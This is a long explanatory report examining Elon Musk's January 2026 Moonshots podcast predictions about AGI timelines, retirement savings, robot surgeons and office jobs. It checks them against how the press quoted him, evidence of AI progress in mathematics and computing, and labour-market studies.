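# Elon Musk's claims on the Moonshots podcast that AI will make retirement savings irrelevant and surgeons obsolete

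## What Musk said on the podcast and how the claims spread

In an interview released on 6 January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that artificial intelligence and robots would make goods and services so plentiful that people don't need to save for retirement. He also said that AI would replace office workers before manual workers, that by 2030 it would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined, and that Tesla's humanoid robot would outperform the best surgeons in about three years. News outlets repeated these predictions throughout the year, and in late October Musk returned to the one about retirement savings.

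Musk argues that once AI can do intellectual work and robots can do physical work, production will cost little more than materials and electricity. Prices would then fall, and a person without wages or savings could still live well. Surgery is his example of how this would change a service that is now scarce and expensive. A listener can accept some of these steps and reject others, so the exact claim at each step matters.

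### The interview

Musk's hosts were Peter Diamandis, who trained as a doctor and founded the XPRIZE technology competitions, and Dave Blundin, an investor who helps teach a course on AI start-ups at MIT. They recorded the episode of Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. Near the end, the three men agreed to meet again every year, and Blundin promised to return "One year from today, December 22", which dates the recording to 22 December 2025. Counting from that day, Musk's "next year" is 2026, and his "three years" end in December 2028.

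The conversation was friendly, and nobody in the room pressed Musk for the evidence behind his dates. Diamandis has known Musk for 26 years and said at the outset that he wanted to give listeners "a dose of optimism". Musk had Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, make fun of Diamandis, which started a running joke about monetizing hope. Blundin objected to the 2030 forecast only because he found it "way pessimistic". Musk also had money at stake, since Tesla plans to build the robots he was describing in 8 million square feet of new space at the same site. Neither the friendly tone nor his financial interest makes the forecasts wrong.

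Two transcripts of the episode are circulating. The Singju Post (2026) names the speakers, while Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026) has timestamps but labels the speakers only by letter. Both contain mistakes. The Singju Post credits Diamandis with several dreamy remarks that clearly came from Grok, and the two transcripts disagree over whether Musk or Diamandis said that people would be frightened by so much change. They match almost word for word on the sentences that made the news. Most of those sentences fall within a half-hour stretch of a recording that lasts nearly three hours, much of it about solar power, rockets and data centres in orbit.

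### The claims and the questions behind them

When Diamandis asked for a timeline, Musk replied that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Musk qualified the forecast with "I think" and offered no test for whether AGI had arrived. Diamandis then reminded him of an earlier forecast that AI would match the whole human race by 2029 or 2030, and Musk restated it more strongly: "I'm confident by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined."

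Asked when all white-collar work would be gone, Musk named no year. He expected white-collar work, which involves handling information and not moving physical objects, to go before manual work, because software can already type and click, while manual work has to wait for robots. He said AI could do "probably half or more of those jobs right now" and had not taken them because of "a lot of inertia". His estimate is about what AI can do, not how many people will lose their jobs or when.

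Diamandis had to ask three times how people would live after that. Musk's answer was universal high income, his term for a future in which everyone can have the goods and services they want, mainly because prices fall. He had already promised "universal high income (not merely basic income)" on his social network X in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. To distinguish Musk's idea from it, Diamandis suggested speaking of "universal high stuff" and services instead, and Musk agreed. Musk was tentative about how this would work. He first called it "a good question", then said he was "open to ideas", and finally offered a "best guess" that prices would drop.

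Musk made the remark about saving after Diamandis asked who would buy the machines' output if labour cost nothing and profits soared, and whether the government would tax the profits and hand the money out. Musk first offered "one side recommendation", which was not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement". In 10 or 20 years, he said, "it won't matter". "If any of the things that we've said are true," he added, such saving "will be irrelevant". Diamandis said that a retired person would get a home, health care and entertainment anyway. Musk returned to the question of buyers eleven minutes later, when he suggested that governments could simply send people money.

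Surgery came up as one of "the good things" about the future. Musk said that great surgeons are few and that doctors take a very long time to train. Diamandis asked when Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla first showed as a prototype in 2022, would be better than the best surgeons. "Three years," said Musk. He added that he meant three years "at scale", by which time there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. Musk was forecasting both the robots' skill and their number, so a single robot that operated brilliantly would fulfil only part of his prediction.

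Musk returned to the subject within three minutes and at first repeated "Three years". He then allowed for "a little margin" and settled on "Better than any human in four years", which means December 2029. He said that at five years it would not even be close.

Musk then said that everyone would have access to care "better than what the president receives right now". It was the host, Diamandis, who said, "So don't go into medical school," and Musk agreed, "Yes. Pointless." He went on to say the same of all education, except for people who want the company of other students.

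### What reporters left out

Musk hedged more in the conversation than the headlines suggest. The most important omission was the condition he attached to his savings advice. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant because AI is going* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted the advice in Fortune without that condition. *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions, Advises You* (Dellinger, 2026) quoted only the second half of Musk's conditional sentence and capitalized its first word, so that it read as a complete sentence. Other coverage was more careful, including Fortune's January story about surgeons, which quoted the full sentence.

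Musk said that saving would be irrelevant if *any* of the predictions came true. Taken literally, this is odd, because a pensioner would still have to pay for food and rent if AGI arrived without cheap robots. Presumably he meant that the predictions had to come true more or less together.

Early on, Diamandis asked how the world could get to universal high income instead of social unrest, and Musk predicted both. An hour later he forecast "radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity", all at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the warning of unrest towards the end of the story. It deserves a more prominent place in any account of the savings advice, because a household would want money in reserve during a turbulent transition.

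In both transcripts, Diamandis interrupts Musk's advice between "it won't matter" and the condition, saying "Either we're not going to be here". Musk continues with "Or" and the claim that nobody will need to save. The exchange suggests that savings could become useless either because of abundance or because nobody is left to spend them. Musk had also begun his account of universal high income by assuming "a benign scenario".

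Musk said of universal high income, "So it's not like I got this all figured out." Less than a minute after telling listeners not to save, he agreed with Blundin that nobody could predict how the change would unfold, and said this was why people call it a singularity. He also said that it was better for one's quality of life to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. Quiroz-Gutierrez, Dellinger and Fortune's story about surgeons all leave out these remarks. The remarks weaken the forecast as financial advice, since Musk presented his optimism partly as a decision about how to live.

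Fortune's story also dropped qualifications from Musk's medical forecasts. It reported his three-year forecast for surgeons but left out his revision to four years. Musk had said that "maybe" everyone would have better care within five years than anyone has today, and Quiroz-Gutierrez omitted the "maybe".

### Two readings of "in 10 or 20 years"

The meaning of Musk's spoken remark about saving depends on where the full stop is placed in writing. Quiroz-Gutierrez and Dellinger both put it at the end, so that Musk tells people not to save "for retirement in 10 or 20 years". This would mean he is addressing people who will retire between about 2035 and 2045. In both transcripts, the full stop comes after "retirement" and a new sentence starts with "In". Musk would then be saying that savings will become useless to everyone some time between 2035 and 2045.

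The second reading fits better with what he had said elsewhere. At the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk compared future work to growing vegetables in the backyard, which people would do because they liked it. He had been saying that work would become "optional" within 10 to 20 years, and a month before the podcast he gave the same estimate for the arrival of abundance.

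The two readings differ in practice. The first does not cover a 62-year-old woman who plans to stop work in 2028. The second does, but if Musk's date is right, she still needs money for 7 to 17 years of retirement before the abundance comes. The first reading, taken strictly, also does not apply to a 30-year-old man who expects to retire around 2060, but under the second, he does not need to save.

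### From December 2025 to November 2026

Musk had made the claim about savings before he recorded the podcast with Diamandis. In December 2025 the investor Ray Dalio announced that he would follow Michael and Susan Dell in donating to "Trump accounts", the savings and investment accounts that a US law had created for newborns and other young Americans. Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income' and make saving money* quotes the reply that Musk posted on X on 17 December, five days before the recording. He called the Dells' donation a "nice gesture" but said, without giving a date or condition, that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money".

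Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's story about the podcast on 12 January and republished it on 26 April under the new date, with the original date in a note at the end. The remark therefore circulated again in spring, although the text said the podcast was from January. By then Musk had returned to Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, saying in a March episode that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future" and that the economy would grow more than tenfold in ten years.

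*Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the prediction about money on 12 June, the day SpaceX's stock-market listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Six weeks later, a Nigerian outlet published a much firmer version in the headline *Elon Musk Predicts Money Won’t Be Relevant in 10 Years* (THISDAYLIVE, 2026). Musk also told The Economist that summer that AI might overtake humanity's combined intelligence in about five years, according to the Ukrainian report *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (InternetUA, 2026). That would be 2031, a year later than the date he had been "confident" about in December.

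In the last week of October, the X user @battleangelviv joked about excusing "questionable financial decisions" because abundance was coming. The user added that people should not be "totally reckless", but that "most of it won't matter in a few years anyway". Musk replied that saving for "the distant future" was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". Dellinger quoted both posts alongside Musk's remark to the biographer Walter Isaacson earlier that month that only AI and robots could solve the national debt. Musk had also made that argument on the podcast.

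The October reply treats the abundance as a settled fact and covers all long-term saving, whereas the January podcast advice concerned retirement. But it applies only to "the distant future," which excludes an emergency fund or next year's rent, and most of the headlines did not make that clear. *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars, Says Saving Money* (Landymore, 2026) contrasted the advice with Musk's own fortune. *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026) brought it to readers in the Gulf two days later, again with "Saving money is pointless" in the headline.

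IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) says under its headline that the prediction "remains conditional". That is true of the podcast, and InternetUA included the "if" when it described the January interview. But Musk's December and October posts contain no condition, so a writer who cites those two posts as unconditional advice not to save is quoting him correctly.

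## The forecast that AI will exceed all human intelligence by 2030

Musk expects cheap production to begin with capable AI. He predicted AGI in 2026 and AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity by 2030. Although 2030 is still some way off, Musk explained how he arrived at that date, and the events of 2026 are relevant to his reasoning.

### Tenfold a year

Musk said hardly anyone in AI understood how much more intelligence a given amount of computer memory could hold. In The Singju Post's transcript, Blundin asks whether he means a factor of 100, and Musk says yes. He expected better algorithms to deliver that gain on the same computer. Since computers are improving too, he put overall progress at "like a 10x improvement per year type of thing" and expected it to continue for the foreseeable future.

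Musk was measuring intelligence against file size. An AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. A trillion parameters fill 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 500 at 4 bits. Storing them at 4 bits therefore gives four times the intelligence per gigabyte, if the model still works as well. Savings like this make part of the hundredfold gain believable, but Musk offered no measurement for the rest. He argued that the algorithm behind intelligence must be simple, because human DNA encodes it and DNA is not very long. But a brain also learns from years of experience, and a simple algorithm can still need an enormous amount of computing. He made a better case in passing when he called the brain a "20-watt meat computer", which shows that AI has room to become more efficient. xAI was about to switch on a one-gigawatt training centre in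 Memphis, and that much power would run 50 million brains.

Growth of tenfold a year from December 2025 would amount to a 10,000-fold increase by the end of 2029 and a 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2030. If algorithms supplied a hundredfold gain over those five years, better chips and bigger budgets would have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000, or about fourfold growth every year. Yet Musk also said that electricity would hold AI back for at least the next two years, and that the power supply was growing in "a sort of slow, linear fashion". He did not explain how this was compatible with tenfold annual growth.

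Musk also never said what would grow tenfold. It cannot be IQ, which only ranks people against one another, so a score of 1,000 would be meaningless. The arithmetic requires a countable quantity, such as calculations per second, hours of work or problems solved.

The length of task that AI models can complete has grown at roughly Musk's rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes models' "time horizons" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released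 in November 2025. At tenfold a year, the best model would reach 49 hours in November 2026 and 490,000 hours in November 2030. That would be a year's work for 245 people, which is far less than all humans combined can do.

The trend may not last. The LessWrong post forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. When Metavert read METR's data in October 2026, METR had last updated it on 8 May, so the figures cannot show whether the autumn's models kept up the pace. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, which is always much shorter. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the two lengths used to move together but have since diverged. The shorter one is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over work without checking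 it.

### What "all humans combined" could mean

Musk's forecast could refer to computation, useful output, or the hardest problems anyone can solve. AI could surpass humanity on these measures at very different times.

For computation, the test is whether the world's AI chips perform more operations per second than eight billion brains. Joe Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match one brain, given the right software. A leading AI chip manages about that many. In the interview, Blundin spoke of 20 million such chips for 2026. Starting from 20 million chips at the end of that year and a world population of 8.3 billion, the crossover would come in these years:

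| Chips needed to match one person | Total grows tenfold a year | Total grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 100 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 10,000 | 2033 | 2040 |

Musk's date is reasonable if one chip can match one person and growth is tenfold a year. At that rate, needing 100 chips to match one person would delay the crossover by only two years. Threefold annual growth would delay it by at least three years, and by seven if one person's work takes 10,000 chips. The forecast fails in this sense if the world's AI chips perform fewer than about 8 × 10^24 operations per second at the end of 2030. Exceeding that total would still be weak evidence about intelligence, because a chip running a poor program counts as much as one running a good program.

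If the forecast is about output, it would be correct only if AI did more than half of the world's intellectual work, measured by value, by the end of 2030. Counting words or lines of code would make the forecast true far too early, since AI produces both in bulk.

Under the last meaning, which concerns difficulty, AI would have to solve problems in field after field that all the experts combined have failed to solve. The forecast would be wrong in this sense if human teams in even one major science still solved problems that AI could not.

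### Mathematics in 2026

Late in the recording Musk said, "Math's going to be extremely trivial for AI." Mathematics is a good test of the claim about hard problems, because a proof is either right or wrong and generations of experts have tried to solve its famous problems.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 together, when the best single year brought four. The pace is therefore more than 60 times what it was. AI found some of the solutions alone, and people with heavy AI assistance found others. On 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how regularly the prime numbers are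 spaced.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. One paper ruled out a quarter of the region where exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could still exist, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver.

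Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying cases until one fails, made up only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

"Extremely trivial" is still too strong, because OpenAI's model succeeded on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, or about 9%. But AI and its human partners have made more progress on famous problems in half a year than the profession did in a generation, so something close to Musk's 2030 forecast has already happened in this one activity.

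Other sciences may not advance as quickly as mathematics. Musk thought AI could discover new physics in existing data, since it would be odd if people had already found everything there. That is a fair point, but a new theory in physics often has to wait for an experiment to test it, while a computer can check a mathematical proof the same day.

Even in mathematics, the count of solved problems will become a worse guide to AI's progress. The mathematician Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon in September that AI was using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them teaches nobody anything. The count could therefore fall while AI keeps improving. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark that sorts unsolved problems by how significant mathematicians think they are, which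 makes it a better test than a simple count.

### From solved problems to useful work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them. But that takes time, and AI could outdo everyone on the hardest problems while adding little to world production, which Musk's promise of abundance depends on.

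The clearest evidence on output comes from AI companies. Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its code. The increase in code does not show that they are 45 times as productive, because a longer program takes more work to maintain and is not necessarily better.

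Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gives a more informative figure. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even so, the gap between writing 90% of the code and leading about a quarter of the work shows how much depends on deciding what to do. Anthropic is also among the most favourable workplaces for AI, since its staff build the tools they use.

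### Did AGI arrive in 2026?

Musk hinted at what he expected from AGI when he said in the interview that AI could not yet do rocket engineering but probably would within a year, or would at least be "meaningfully helpful". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, whether AGI has arrived depends on whose definition one uses.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AI has not reached that standard. Much valuable work is physical, and even at Anthropic, people led about three quarters of the research in August.

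*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a lower threshold, defining a system as "competent" AGI if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. There is a strong case that the best models of late 2026 meet this definition. They are far above the median in mathematics and programming, and the main doubts are about how reliable they are on long tasks and how well they learn on the job.

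*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Because the mathematics score was already at its maximum, the breakthroughs of 2026 could not raise it, and reaching AGI on this definition depends on progress in other abilities, above all memory.

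Musk's forecast for 2026 is thus defensible under DeepMind's definition but wrong under OpenAI's. A month after the recording, he used a much harder standard at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* reports him saying that AI could be smarter than any individual human "this year", and Vanguard (2026) quotes him as allowing for "next year at the latest".

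### How soon the rest could follow

Musk's date for when AI will overtake humanity as a whole has become slightly later. He gave it as "2030 or 2031" at Davos and about 2031 in his July interview with The Economist. He also predicted in that interview that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to the description of the video *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a day.

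Musk has made five-year forecasts before. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 and smarter than every human on Earth within five years. "Every human" may have meant each person separately rather than everyone combined. If so, his later forecasts predict a more capable AI, but at a later date.

Some people who don't sell robots have also moved their forecasts earlier. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. If AI improves as quickly at AI research, it will help build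 still better AI. Patel's forecast is close to Musk's in timing but more modest, since matching the best expert in each field is a lower bar than exceeding all humans combined.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, and gave a median date of 2040 in a 27 November debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had argued for a slower path in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. AI research needs both ideas and the computing power to test them, so a company with a million automated researchers would soon run short of chips.

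Patel and Erdil are partly forecasting different things, because full automation includes work that office experts don't do. But they also disagree about whether the leap in mathematics will carry over to AI research, where testing an idea can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Anthropic's figures could help settle this. If Claude comes to lead most of the company's research and new models improve no faster than before, Erdil is probably right about the bottleneck. If progress speeds up as Claude's share rises, Musk's forecast of 2030 or 2031 becomes much easier to believe.

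## Why Musk expects office jobs to go first

Musk argues that AI can take over computer work before manual work because software can change information but needs a robot to move an object. Even when AI can do a job, an employer still has to decide to use it instead of a person. He expects habit to delay that decision for a while, until competition from companies that use more AI forces the rest to follow or close.

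### Atoms, bits and inertia

Musk contrasted work that changes "bits of information", such as education, with work that has to "shape atoms". In The Singju Post's transcript, he first estimates that AI can already do "half of all jobs", then narrows this to half or more of white-collar jobs. He cited no evidence for the figure, which could mean that AI can do everything in half of the jobs or half of the work in every job. These would have very different effects on employment.

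Musk gave no date either. The episode summary that accompanies the transcript from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis credits him with predicting massive disruption to white-collar work within three to seven years. But Diamandis named that period, saying it was the one that worried him, and Musk replied only that the transition would be bumpy.

Musk explained the delay by saying that people "just keep doing the same thing for quite some time". He said a company that pays people for work AI could do will survive until it has to compete with one that uses more AI. Musk's own example of education fits this argument poorly, because a state school or a tax office cannot lose its clients to a cheaper rival within months, as an advertising agency can, and so competition gives it little reason to change.

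### The spreadsheet analogy

Musk compared AI to spreadsheets and concluded that companies that are "entirely AI will demolish companies that are not". "Computer" was once a job title, and he described skyscrapers full of people, mostly women, who calculated bank interest or the results of experiments by hand. One laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms several hundred of them. He said a company that still calculated even a few cells by hand could not compete with one whose spreadsheet was fully automatic.

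Musk is right that one slow step can hold up a fast process. If software drafts a contract in a minute and a manager takes two days to approve it, the customer waits two days. A competitor that removes the manager's approval step can deliver the same afternoon.

A spreadsheet formula gives the same correct answer every time, so a bank that replaced its clerks with spreadsheets lost no accuracy. But AI models still fail at some long tasks, and a customer may be paying for a manager to check the work. Musk complained that the person filling in a spreadsheet cell by hand "gets it wrong a bunch of the time", but with a contract, the person may be the one who catches the software's mistake.

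Human computers did only arithmetic. Other people at the bank set the interest rate, persuaded customers to borrow and took the blame when a loan went bad, and the spreadsheet did none of that. The analogy fits jobs that consist of one kind of task that a machine does reliably, but most office jobs mix several kinds.

### Tasks and jobs

Suppose 100 people process insurance claims, and AI takes over 80% of the work on each claim without adding any new work. Each person then needs a fifth of the time per claim and can process up to five times as many. If checking the AI's work takes another 10% of the original time, output per person rises only 3.3-fold.

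How many people keep their jobs depends on how many claims come in. If the number stays the same, 20 people can do the work of 100. If it doubles, the company needs 40 people, and if it grows fivefold, the company needs all 100.

Lower prices can produce that growth. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls to a fifth. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For a constant elasticity *e*, the company needs 100 × 5^(*e* − 1) people. An elasticity of 1 leaves employment at 100, while 0.5 reduces it to 45 and 1.5 raises it to 224. Insurance claims probably have a low elasticity, because cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents. Software may have a high one, since many small businesses would order custom programs if they could afford them.

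By the same arithmetic, the effect on jobs depends on whether "half" means half of the work in every job or all of the work in half of the jobs. If AI can do half of the work in every job, output per worker can at most double, and a moderate rise in demand would save many of the jobs. That limit rises to fivefold when AI does 80% of the work and twentyfold at 95%, and it disappears only at 100%. If AI can do all of the work in half of the jobs, no rise in demand can save those jobs, because a company needs nobody to do them however much it sells. Musk's all-AI company is this extreme case.

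### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which handles payroll for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could take on, and divided them into five groups.

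They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

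Employers mainly hired fewer young people, while departures of young workers fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. This fits Musk's idea of inertia, since leaving a vacancy open is easier than dismissing someone. But a workforce can still shrink quickly this way. A company that loses 15% of its staff every year and replaces nobody will be half its original size in a little over four years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which are sorted by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) by which an occupation's conversations leaned towards Claude doing the task. In occupations where people mostly used Claude for help, employment showed no clear fall among young workers and rose slightly among workers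 in their forties. This is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, because high interest rates or remote work would not be expected to reduce employment specifically in jobs that people delegate to a chatbot. However, the records cover only one company's AI, and Claude itself does the sorting.

The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. One reason for caution is that the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. That could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt graduates, or that AI is good at exactly what colleges teach.

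The pandemic also complicates the picture. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed in 2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the 2020 gain, and the other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019. Nearly all of that further fall came after ChatGPT's release, whereas a correction to the pandemic boom should have ended once the gain was reversed.

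### Why other studies find little

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab measured how the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and, as they wrote for Brookings, found it broadly stable. Their October 2025 report, summarized in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI became common at work. It found no visible connection between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The lab reached a similar result in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). A review by the International Labour Organization that month also found little large-scale displacement.

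These results are compatible with lower employment among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group lowers total employment by only about 1%, which is easy to miss.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, with data since extended to early 2026) reports that the number of workers under 30 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 8% per standard deviation of exposure. Total employment in those occupations fell by about 2%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Since under-30s hold about a quarter of these jobs, their losses alone would account for the 2%. The losses were in clerical and customer-facing work and were larger among people without a degree. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, so here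 too employers seem to have hired fewer people rather than dismissed more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed young workers when they checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, which is within the margin of error. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average US employer, and large firms may have cut back on young staff more sharply than small ones. If so, the 19% overstates the problem for the country as a whole.

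The monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate is too small to settle the matter. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it to track how often young people without work moved into highly exposed jobs. That rate started at 2.65% and hardly changed relative to the rate for people aged 30 to 49. But the standard error was 0.4 percentage points, so the survey could not rule out a fall of more than a quarter.

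Office employment looks weaker when counted by industry than by occupation. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce over 40% of US GDP and employ about 20% of workers. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these industries lost jobs over three years while their output grew. But the losses began well before the recent advances in AI, and Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists pandemic over-hiring and general streamlining as causes alongside automation.

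The difference arises partly because the main ADP analysis covers only firms that survived the whole period, and surviving firms tend to grow. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about Musk's third step, in which new companies with few staff take business from old ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but few of the firms have fewer than ten employees, so the data could miss all-AI companies that are starting to win customers.

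### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reported 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, more than 16 times October's number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts for those months fell by 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and unemployment was 4.1% in October.

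The AI total is fewer than one in a thousand US jobs. It could be too high, because employers choose which reason to give for layoffs, and investors may prefer "AI" to "weak sales". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports sensible advice from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. The total could be too low, because a company that stops recruiting graduates announces nothing, and the payroll records suggest that this is the more common response.

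Not all of these are office jobs. In November, consumer-goods makers and insurers cited AI, whereas earlier it had mostly been technology companies. In one recent case, Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce, whose work includes making and moving goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030.

### Call centres

Customer service is a good test of Musk's argument, because nearly all the work is digital and companies can switch to a cheaper supplier. In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In its 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

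The decline in call-centre jobs began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Offshoring cannot explain it, since moving a job from Ohio to Manila leaves the world total unchanged. A general slump in office work does not explain it either. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office and administrative jobs, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while the other jobs have kept growing. The timing does not prove that chatbots are responsible, but employers are trying to use them to reduce call-centre staff. The call-centre company TP wants to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

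The Philippines appears to contradict all this. Its industry association says that contact centres and related business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of just under 4%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Job losses from AI should have appeared early there. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the World Bank considers the country's risk of losing jobs to AI unusually high for its income level, and more than 40% of its workers do routine tasks.

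Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine number covers 2025 and includes back-office work, while Revelio's series covers call centres and runs into 2026. A country can also gain jobs in a shrinking industry if other countries lose more, and AI may help it do so. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that something similar may now be happening with labour, as language becomes less of an obstacle to hiring across borders.

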